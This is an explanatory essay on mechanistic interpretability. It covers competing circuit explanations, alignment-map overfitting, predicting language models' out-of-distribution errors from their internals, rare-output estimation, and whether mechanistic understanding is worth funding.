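Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rivals in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, including:

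(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

The two formulas always give the same answer but compute different things along the way. If a and b are both 1, both expressions in brackets are 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They removed parts of it in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, a circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways that were consistent with their activations. They also searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values of two candidate formulas, and found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, some for each formula.

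As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only in a connection that hardly matters, and XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for telling mechanisms apart. When the team trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though going beyond four gates brought no clear further reduction. But the problem persists with richer data. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but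 think that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, which are linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this limit, under certain assumptions, a researcher can find a perfect match between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that every layer's activations still distinguish all possible inputs, and that in every layer, each possible answer results from some setting of the activations. The proof also assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

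Roughly, an unlimited map can work as a lookup table. It can pair the activations for each input with whatever value the algorithm would have at that point, and it can supply activations for each swap that make the rest of the network give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Their experiments show that ordinary training can find such maps. On the task with two pairs of items, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the comparisons are harder to find there. With a small neural network as a more flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. It even exceeded 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

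The team found the same problem in language models. They used sentences like "Anna and Ben met at the station. Ben gave a ticket to", which a competent model completes with "Anna". Their simple algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The flexible map reached 100% IIA on untrained models with 31 million to 410 million weights, none of which could do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but its IIA was nearly perfect from the start.

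One reply is to allow only linear maps. With a linear map, IIA rose during training roughly as the network's performance improved, as it should if the method detects something the network has learned. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a conventionally trained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps are more trustworthy but say they cannot formally justify it. Even with linear maps, IIA sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy, so these maps may also supply part of the solution themselves.

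Another reply is to test the map on data it wasn't trained on. When the team trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low, as expected of a lookup table, which has no entries for names outside its training set.

### Predicting new data and accommodating old data

An explanation accommodates the data its authors used to construct it and predicts data they did not use. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that this difference matters because of overfitting, in which a flexible theory fits accidents of the sample as well as the real pattern. When nobody can see how a theorist arrived at a theory, successful prediction is evidence that the theorist did not overfit. Prediction has no special advantage if the theorist is known to have balanced fit against complexity properly, and a theory fitted to all the data may then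 be better because it uses more evidence.

Researchers know how flexible an alignment map is because they choose it themselves. But as Sutter and colleagues point out, they have no agreed rule for how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. An earlier debate about probes left the same question open, because a complex probe can also memorise its examples. Without such a rule, researchers have to rely more on prediction.

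The new data also have to include the kinds of input the claim covers. The flexible map predicted swaps it had not been trained on as long as the names were familiar. A claim that a network tracks the order of names in general should also be tested on unfamiliar names. Passing that test would not show that knowing the mechanism improves forecasts of the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because a correct account of one circuit may still be of little use in predicting what the whole network will do.

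### Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose explanatory virtues, which are properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They define accuracy as the probability of the original data if the explanation is true, and fruitfulness as the same probability for data that nobody had when the explanation was devised. Other virtues include simplicity, internal consistency and reliance on general laws.

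They also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small change improves the value of

log(accuracy) − complexity.

Suppose an explanation takes 100 bits to write down and gives the data a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. Its value is the base-2 logarithm of that probability minus its length in bits, or −40 − 100 = −140. A researcher then adds an exception that takes 12 more bits and raises the probability to 2⁻³⁵. The value falls to −35 − 112 = −147, because the exception improves the fit by only 5 bits.

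Another virtue, co-explanation, is the extent to which an explanation accounts for several observations together. Its measure is

log [P(all the observations) / product of P(each observation)],

with every probability calculated on the assumption that the explanation is true. If two observations each have a probability of ½ but always occur together, the measure is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. If they are independent, it is zero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that circuit research does poorly here because researchers usually explain one task at a time. They criticise sparse autoencoders for being too easy to vary, since some features hardly affect the network's output and researchers can add more without clear justification. They judge compact proofs to be especially promising, though Jaburi has helped to develop them.

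These virtues can rule out contrived explanations such as the lookup-table maps, but more than one explanation may remain. Complexity depends on the measure used, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability has no settled measure of it. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different mechanism.

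A more direct approach is to look for an intervention for which rival explanations of a network predict different results. Joshi and colleagues compare this to bringing a magnet near two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised. Researchers can work out what each explanation predicts for swaps that nobody has tried, then run the ones where the predictions differ.

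Sometimes no intervention can distinguish between two explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks might be like this. If so, researchers could predict and control a network using whichever explanation is more convenient, but no experiment could show them which mechanism is really there.

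## Does knowing the mechanism improve prediction on new inputs?

A researcher who has confirmed a mechanism on familiar inputs may still not know what the network will do with unfamiliar ones. In 2025 two teams tested whether a network's internals help predict this. One found that the activations that cause a language model's answers are also the best predictors of whether the model has answered an unfamiliar question correctly. The other found that researchers can predict a behaviour well from part of a network even when removing that part makes the behaviour stronger.

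### Predicting whether an answer is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights. They chose five tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had at least partly worked out. They changed each task in two ways that should not affect a model that solves the task systematically, and kept changes that made Llama less accurate.

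| Task | Changes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: does an item's price lie between two others? | different currency sign; typos | 96% | 91%; 80% |
| Names: who receives the object? | names of Chinese poets; reworded question | 98% | 83%; 71% |
| Cities: which country is this city in? | another language; unusual examples | 90% | 86%; 78% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions | new option labels; a distracting extra option | 65% | 60%; 55% |
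| Harry Potter: obey an order to feign ignorance of the books | longer passages; reworded request | 97% | 96%; 92% |

The team scored each method by AUC-ROC, as Zhou and colleagues did. AUC-ROC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

The simplest baseline was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the words of its own answer. Another was a probe trained on activations from answers labelled right or wrong. Researchers usually train such probes at the last word of the prompt, without checking whether the model uses the activations there to reach its answer.

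Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model reached its answer by its usual mechanism. The names task resembles the one that Sutter and colleagues used, in which Ben gives something to somebody and the model should answer "Anna". The simple causal model again has one intermediate variable, here whether the answer is the first or the second person named. The method then works as follows:

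1. Find the activations that hold this variable, using distributed alignment search on familiar sentences that the model completes correctly.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar sentence and note its answer. Suppose it picks the first person named.
3. Copy the variable's activations from that run into runs on k familiar sentences.
4. Count how often the model now picks the first person named in those sentences too.

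The score is the share of the k runs in which it does so. If odd wording has disrupted the mechanism, the copied activations will not hold a clear position, so the score will be low.

Value probing uses the same activations but takes less compute. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value, here "first" or "second", from these activations and use the classifier's confidence as the score. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be hard to collect for a task the model does well.

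Results on familiar inputs were mixed. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on names, against 0.935 for confidence, but on prices a probe at the last word did better (0.955 against 0.907). On unfamiliar inputs, counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 settings and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over prior baselines. It scored 0.997 with Chinese names and 0.856 with a different currency sign, while confidence scored 0.767 and 0.631. Value probing was usually less accurate and scored 0.611 with Chinese names.

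In the cities task, counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence grew as the inputs became stranger. The researchers put two example cities from one country in the prompt, then asked about a city elsewhere. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly fell, and confidence predicted errors as well as counterfactual simulation did (0.933 and 0.932). When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence's score for predicting errors dropped to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.931.

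Counterfactual simulation differs from the baselines in several ways at once, so its success does not show how much knowing the mechanism helps. A cleaner comparison applies the same kind of probe to the last word of the prompt and to the activations that hold the causal variable. These locations are the same for MMLU and Harry Potter. In all six settings for the other tasks, the probe did better at the causal variable, averaging about 0.81 against 0.70, so knowing where to look helped even with an ordinary probe. Huang and colleagues also found that probes at many locations in the network predict correctness on familiar inputs, but only a few of these still work on unfamiliar ones. Those few are at the locations that causally affect the answer.

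### Where the method stops helping

On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. These questions range from abstract algebra to international law. The known mechanism explains how the model selects one of the listed options, which is common to all of them, but not how it works out the answer. With an added false option that read "The correct answer is A", counterfactual simulation scored slightly higher than confidence, at 0.810 against 0.770.

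The very high scores on names and prices are also less useful than they look, because the causal model for each task is a procedure for finding the right answer. Anyone who can apply that procedure to the input can check the model's answer without looking at any activations. The cities task is a better test because its causal model specifies only that the model retrieves a country and then names it, so someone who knew this would still have to look up the country to check the answer.

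Predictions, measured by AUC-ROC, improved as the account of the mechanism became more accurate, measured by interchange intervention accuracy, but stopped improving once interchange accuracy was close to 1. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. For example, a model might always identify the city named in a question and still recall the wrong country.

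The method also has to run the model on the new input, so it evaluates an answer the model has already given. This would help a hospital decide which answers a doctor should check, but it would not help a developer predict which kinds of question the model will get wrong. Each answer also requires k further runs, which takes so much compute that the team did not try the method on a 70-billion-parameter model.

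### Predicting which rule a network has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict how a network treats unfamiliar inputs using only its internal activity on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are

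counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

The string)(() shows the difference:

| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last number is 0, so the counting rule accepts the string. But the second closing bracket has nothing to close, which makes the third number negative, so the nesting rule rejects the string.

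The team left all such strings out of the training data, so every training string satisfied both rules, like (()), or neither, like )). All 270 networks labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, so their accuracy did not show which rule they had learned. The two sealed devices that both double every number up to 10 present the same problem.

The networks then labelled 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule requires. Many others fell in between. Eighteen single-layer networks accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise, which nobody could have predicted from their earlier performance. They cannot have relied on this first-symbol rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones.

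To predict these differences, Li and colleagues examined where attention heads attend at the end of a string, when the network classifies it. Attention heads are the units within an attention layer that each determine how much information to take from every earlier position. Some heads separated positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, which the team called violations, from all other positions. The team counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

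Hierarchical heads came in two main types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the string's last position is a violation, and to the other positions otherwise.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings rejected most of the unfamiliar ones. Of all the two- and three-layer networks that rejected most unfamiliar strings, 68% had such a head. A predictor based on the presence of a hierarchical head, fitted on 150 networks and tested on the other 120, had an AUC-ROC of 0.85.

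However, the training settings alone gave 0.95. These were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights. The training settings therefore predicted each network's rule better than its internals did. But when the team withheld every network with a particular combination of layers and weight decay and tested on those, the training settings scored 0.54, close to guessing, while the heads scored 0.73. As in Huang and colleagues' study, internals were most useful when conditions changed.

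### When removing a predictor strengthens the rule

Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads helped to carry out the nesting rule. They forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes the attention patterns but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. On unfamiliar strings, this made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less, but made networks with sign-matching heads follow it more. Doing this to one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicts that a network will follow the nesting rule, even though those heads make it follow the rule less well.

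This result holds when the team classifies heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings, but the predictions relied on what heads do on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings attend to violations on unfamiliar ones. When the team classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, flattening attention in either type of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. So the heads behind the original predictions helped the rule more often than the reversal suggests.

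The experiment also shows that a test on familiar data can miss what a head does on unfamiliar data. Flattening attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. Whatever the reason, seeing no change on familiar inputs after removing a part is only weak evidence that the part does not matter.

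The team repeated the study with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. In the training data, the first auxiliary verb in the sentence was always the main clause's auxiliary, so moving the first auxiliary and moving the main clause's auxiliary produced the same question. The two rules produce different questions from an unfamiliar sentence such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

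Fifty-nine of the 79 networks had a head that attended to the main auxiliary on most familiar sentences. About 76% of these networks preferred the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and they made up 85% of all the networks that did. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks, or 67%, preferred that rule, so finding the head raises the probability only from 67% to 76%. Removing the heads changed the results by less than a percentage point, so they neither supported nor suppressed the rule that their presence predicted. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

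### Do the two results conflict?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. Li and colleagues conclude that a feature can help predict behaviour even if it does not help produce it. They present their aim as instrumentalist, since they accept any pattern that predicts well, whether or not it is part of the mechanism.

Both conclusions may be right because the teams predicted different things. Suppose one factory makes cars with good brakes and fits each with a heavy roof rack, while another makes cars with poor brakes and no rack. A buyer can use the rack to identify the cars that stop quickly, even though removing it would make them stop slightly sooner. But a driver can't use the rack to tell when the brakes are about to fail, because it is there on every trip. The driver needs something that changes with the state of the brakes,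 such as brake fluid pressure.

A network either has a hierarchical head or does not, so the head's presence can help distinguish between networks but not between one network's right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues compared answers from a single model, so they needed a signal that changes with each input. The same explanation fits the early-layer activations that affected every answer but predicted errors poorly. They were part of the mechanism but did not vary with whether the answer was correct.

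If the heads are markers of how training turned out, they should also become less reliable when the training conditions change, as a polygenic score does in a new population. The AUC-ROC did fall, from 0.85 to 0.73, on unseen combinations of settings.

Huang and colleagues' claim that "only" causes can signal errors is too strong, even within one model, because probes on activations outside the mechanism also predicted errors. With the Suriname examples, such a probe scored 0.837, better than confidence. On the reworded names task it scored 0.749, while the same kind of probe on the causal variable scored 0.665. Still, probes on the causal variable usually predicted errors better.

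The sign-matching heads affect the networks' verdicts, but in the opposite direction to what the correlation suggests, so they are not a clear case of prediction without causation either. The heads in the question-forming networks are a better example because removing them changed almost nothing, although they predicted less well.

Neither team tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by applying counterfactual simulation to single strings in the bracket networks. Sign-matching heads predict a network's rule, and the test would check whether they fail to predict which strings the network gets wrong. If these heads predicted those errors as well as violation-detecting heads do, the difference between comparing networks and comparing answers would not explain the two results.

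A company that runs one model and wants to flag doubtful answers needs a signal that varies between inputs, and the mechanism is a good place to look for one. A developer choosing between several trained versions of a model could use any marker that correlates with good behaviour, as long as the versions come from similar training. But Li and colleagues needed hundreds of networks to learn which markers work, and few developers can afford to train hundreds of large ones.

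### An illusion derived from a mechanism

Knowledge of a mechanism can also suggest an input that will make a model fail. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. Language models receive text as a series of numbered pieces with no lengths attached, so the model has to work out the character count itself.

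The team found that several attention heads estimate the character count by attending to the previous line break. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines. To test this explanation, the team replaced the activations that represent 42 characters with those for other counts, and the model's prediction of whether the line would break changed.

The researchers then examined the counting heads on a wider range of text and found that they sometimes attend to the string "@@" instead of a line break. In records of changes to computer code, this string marks a place where counting might sensibly restart. The researchers therefore expected "@@" in ordinary prose to disrupt the count. When they inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the model no longer predicted the line break properly. The counting heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the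 previous break. The string also misled the model when the researchers asked it which of two lines was longer.

As a control, they inserted 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from its original 0.79, but a line break usually remained the most likely continuation. A few strings disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these also looked like code or separators. Strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention away tended to affect the prediction more.

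This prediction meets Douglas's standard better than many others in interpretability, because the mechanism led to a new claim about ordinary inputs, not just edited activations. But the team predicted only that "@@" would disrupt the count, not by how much, and its comparison with 180 strings used a single prompt. A tester could also have found the failure by trying random pairs of characters, but would have needed a reason to try them in a line-breaking task.

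The account of the mechanism may not hold for lines much longer than those on which researchers developed it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents counts from 1 to 150 as points along a twisting curve, which in some dimensions resembles a helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measured how well a model's activations for character counts fit an idealised helix. The fit was good for counts from 20 to 150 (R² of 0.69) but poor for counts from 20 to 300 (0.18). The model may still be able to count characters in longer lines by representing the counts in some other shape, but there is little reason to trust predictions about those lines that rely on the helix.

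### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that testers would need billions of runs to see one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether methods other than ordinary sampling could estimate how likely such outputs are in transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight ways of generating random inputs, and for each one picked 256 words or word fragments that a model would output with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion). They allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ runs (about 65,000), so ordinary sampling would almost always find nothing.

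One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for having searched. Suppose a search makes the triggering inputs 10,000 times as common as they really are, and 10 of 1,000 runs then produce the output. Each success counts for only 1/10,000, so the estimate is

(10 × 1/10,000) / 1,000 = one in a million.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of a rare output without needing to find an input that triggers it. In its best version, the researchers record the model's final activations on n random inputs and split each set into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. They then combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial sets of activations, or over 4 billion from 65,000 runs. The estimate is the share of these sets that would produce the rare output. The method assumes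 that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero when the estimate is exact. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of about 1.4. This suits safety work, where underestimating a danger is usually the worse mistake. Importance sampling had the lowest losses. Activation extrapolation did less well, but still better than ordinary sampling.

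Wu and Hilton describe a case where searching for bad inputs is hopeless, although the result seems to favour it over studying internals. Nobody can feasibly find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function give a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. If a dangerous behaviour in a model had a trigger that was equally hard to find, a search would estimate its probability as zero, while a method based on the model's structure might still give a useful estimate. The study did not show that such a method works on a realistic model. Its experiments covered only single-word outputs and inputs whose words were chosen independently, while the failures that worry developers usually involve long answers or a series of actions.

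*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that, for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no trigger and the estimate falls to zero. Activation extrapolation tends to give estimates that are too high, because extreme values in the activations violate its independence assumption. The paper proposes new scoring rules for comparing methods. It also describes breaking a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplying their probabilities. If one run in 100 reaches the first step, one in 100 of those reaches the second, and one in 100 of those produces the output, the probability is one in a million, and no step requires a million runs.

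None of these methods requires anyone to understand how the model produces the rare output. Activation extrapolation needs only the model's activations and an assumption about their statistics. Anthropic's steering vectors also require access to internals but not knowledge of the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism might help a researcher make a better assumption about which parts are independent, but these experiments did not test that.

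### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use interpretability alongside benchmarks to evaluate models. Two models can get the same benchmark score even if one relies on sound reasoning and the other on shortcuts that will fail on other inputs. They say an interpretation can be used for evaluation only if a test could prove it wrong, other researchers can reproduce it, and it predicts something new.

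The paper's example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and a certain neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men. The two interpretations make the same predictions on the training data. A sentence about a male teacher would distinguish them, because a neuron that responds only to doctors should stay inactive. The interpretation has to predict behaviour on unfamiliar sentences before anyone can use it to decide whether the model needs correcting.

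Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods by these standards and found that none met all three. They rated sparse autoencoders as possibly falsifiable and predictive but not reproducible. Probes did somewhat better because they were reproducible. Networks built to reason through concepts that experts have named were falsifiable but not predictive. Attention patterns met none of the standards. That rating is hard to reconcile with the bracket networks, where attention patterns on familiar strings did predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones. It may be fair for most uses of attention, since researchers often display a pattern without deriving a prediction from it.

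Much of what Lee and colleagues want from interpretability has not been achieved. Researchers cannot yet reliably detect when a model depends on a misleading correlation in its training data, and they have no general way to predict from familiar inputs where it will fail. A feature's meaning can also depend on the kind of text. In one case the paper cites, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in activations from chat conversations, but it did not carry over to text from web pages. Lee and colleagues hope that the geometry of a model's activations will reveal likely failures, such as entangled concepts. They do not settle on which geometric quantity to measure, and different quantities predict different failures.

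Large models make these problems harder. Li and colleagues expect individual heads and random differences in training to matter less in larger models, which would leave less variation for internals to explain. In their experiments, they knew in advance which two rules the networks might learn and could check each prediction against a known answer. Outside artificial tasks, researchers rarely know which rules a model might be following, so they have to think of a dangerous rule before they can look for signs of it in a large model's internals.

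## Is understanding worth paying for before it predicts anything?

Knowledge of internals has improved predictions about neural networks in some settings but not in others. Many defenders of the research would fund it even if its record were worse. Some value understanding for its own sake. Others expect it to bring practical benefits later, because people can reuse the same knowledge many times or because research without a practical aim has often proved useful. All assume that researchers can tell when they have understood something, but psychologists have found that people judge this badly.

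### Understanding for its own sake

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch imagined an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. He argued that people would still need theories, whereas an instrumentalist should have no further use for them. Engineers who described a spaceship to the oracle, for example, might learn that it would explode on take-off, but not how to prevent the explosion.

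This argument shows that explanations have uses besides forecasting, but not that they are valuable in themselves. If the oracle also supplied a working design for anything people asked for, someone who still wanted to know why the spaceship flies would be valuing understanding for its own sake. Many people do value it that way, and governments already pay astronomers to study galaxies that nobody will ever visit or alter. But this doesn't help a funder decide how much to spend, or why to spend it on language models instead of beetles.

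The philosopher Henk de Regt gave one of the best-known accounts of what scientists gain from understanding. His test is whether they can see roughly what follows from a theory without exact calculation, and Chirimuuta applied it to neuroscience. Someone who thinks of a gas as fast-moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. A computer that looked up the pressure in a table could be just as accurate, but its user would not see why the pressure rose. According to a review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, physicists have valued different qualities in a theory, and their skills determine which qualities help them.

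De Regt's account in *Scientific understanding* (2015) gives little support to the idea that understanding has value apart from prediction. He holds that understanding a phenomenon is the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory need not be true, so a simplified or even fictional model can provide understanding, but an insight that supports no predictions does not count as understanding. When a theory is intelligible, scientists can quickly see what to expect in a new case and decide which calculations are worth doing.

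### Unification and accuracy

Another defence is that understanding connects separate facts. The philosopher Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena people have to accept as given. Philip Kitcher revised this idea, writing that science advances understanding by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument (quoted in Trout 2002, *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*).

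Astronomy is the usual example. In the second century, Ptolemy gave each planet its own set of circles. One circle in every set had to keep pace with the Sun, and his theory didn't explain why. Nicolaus Copernicus explained it in 1543 by proposing that the Earth moves around the Sun. Kepler's three laws then described the motion of every planet, and in 1687 Newton's law of gravitation also explained tides, comets and falling objects.

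A short calculation shows how Newton's law connects the last of these with the sky. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/60² of the apple's rate:

9.8 / 3,600 ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared.

The Moon's orbit gives the same number independently. For a circle of radius r = 384 million metres and a period of T = 2.36 million seconds (27.3 days), the acceleration is

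4π²r / T² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared.

Predictions did not become more accurate as the theory became more unified. The historian Owen Gingerich compared old planetary tables with modern calculations and found that tables based on Copernicus were about as inaccurate as those based on Ptolemy. The large gain came with Kepler. When Mercury passed in front of the Sun in 1631, Kepler's tables were wrong by about 10 minutes of arc, a third of the Moon's apparent width. Tables based on Copernicus were wrong by about 5 degrees, 30 times as much.

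At first, Newton's law of gravitation did little to improve forecasts of the planets' positions, because Kepler's ellipses already fitted them well. Forecasts improved after mathematicians learned to calculate how the planets pull on one another and on other bodies. Alexis Clairaut used such calculations to predict that Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun in April 1759, and it did so about a month earlier than he predicted. In 1785 Pierre-Simon Laplace explained slow changes in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn that Kepler's laws do not allow.

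In 1700, Newton's theory was already making predictions that people could check, such as the Moon's acceleration, but a funder who judged him only by the next year's planetary tables would have seen little reason to support him. This case supports funding a theory before it improves planetary forecasts, but it isn't evidence for funding one before it can be tested at all.

Unification can also mislead. For centuries doctors explained almost every illness by an imbalance among four bodily fluids. Their theory was unified and consistent, but false. Trout points out that the history of science has many similar theories.

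### Understanding as an investment

In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019), the researcher John Wentworth defends mechanistic models, which he calls "gears-level", on purely practical grounds. He argues that building one takes extra work at the start but makes every later problem about the same system easier to solve. In his first example, most people solve a maze by trying paths and turning back at dead ends. Someone could instead look for a long chain of connected walls with a single gap. Every shortest route between two points on opposite sides of the chain goes through that gap. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze, so it is worthwhile only for someone who has to solve the same maze repeatedly, with different starting points and exits.

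Wentworth also describes an experiment in which groups of people moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best settings by trial and error, but became little better at predicting how fast the wheel would roll with other settings. They might have had to start again with a different ramp, even though the physics of the wheel would have stayed the same.

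He does not think a mechanistic model is always the better choice. A start-up with six months of money left should test hundreds of advertisements and keep the ones that work, even if it learns nothing about its customers. He also warns against discarding knowledge that nobody can explain. Some peoples of South America prepared manioc, a plant that contains cyanide, using slow steps whose purpose they could not explain. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the steps, and people who ate too much of it over many years fell ill. But once scientists had identified the cyanide, they could test new ways of cooking manioc and breed safer plants.

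People on LessWrong, the online forum where Wentworth published his essay, usually answer yes to this question. In *When Gears Go Wrong*, mr-hire mostly agrees with Wentworth but thinks people there too rarely ask whether such models are a good investment.

An example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. A developer has a black-box forecaster of a model's errors and has to refit it whenever conditions change, for instance when people start using the model in a new language. Each refit costs 1 unit. A mechanistic model of the same errors costs 10 units to build and 0.2 to adapt to each change. After n changes, the developer has spent

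black box: n

mechanistic model: 10 + 0.2n.

The two are equal at n = 12.5, so the mechanistic model is cheaper from the 13th change onwards.

This assumes that the research succeeds. If it has only a one in four chance, the developer will probably spend the 10 units and still pay for every refit. The expected cost is then

10 + (0.25 × 0.2n) + (0.75 × n) = 10 + 0.8n,

which equals n at 50 changes. In general, the break-even point is

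n = F / [p(b − m)],

where F is the cost of the research, p is its chance of success, b is the cost of refitting the black box and m is the cost of adapting the mechanistic model.

The developer can reduce the expected work by finding out early whether the project will fail. If the first 2 units of work reveal whether the other 8 would succeed, the developer does those 8 only a quarter of the time, so the average falls from 10 units to 4. The break-even point then falls from 50 changes to 20. Real pilot projects are less informative, but even a rough early test lowers the break-even point.

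Another assumption is that the knowledge lasts. Suppose conditions change 20 times before the developer replaces the network, which makes everything learned about the old one useless. Research that is certain to succeed then saves 6 units, but research with a one in four chance of success, and no pilot, loses 6 on average. If the knowledge also applied to the next two networks, for 60 changes in all, the risky research would save 2 on average.

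For large neural networks, the effort of refitting a black box is the easiest of these numbers to measure, and it can be very low. Once Zhou and colleagues had rated their questions, fitting a forecaster took four seconds. A developer can also estimate how often conditions will change. Nobody knows how much work a useful mechanistic model of a large language model would take, how likely the research is to succeed, how easily people could adapt the result, or how much of it would apply to the next network. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this is not an estimate of p, because insight into one prompt may not save anyone a later refit. Adapting a mechanistic model may take little work, since the locations Huang and colleagues found on familiar inputs also worked on unfamiliar ones. But they started from partly known mechanisms,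 so we can learn little from their experiment about the initial effort.

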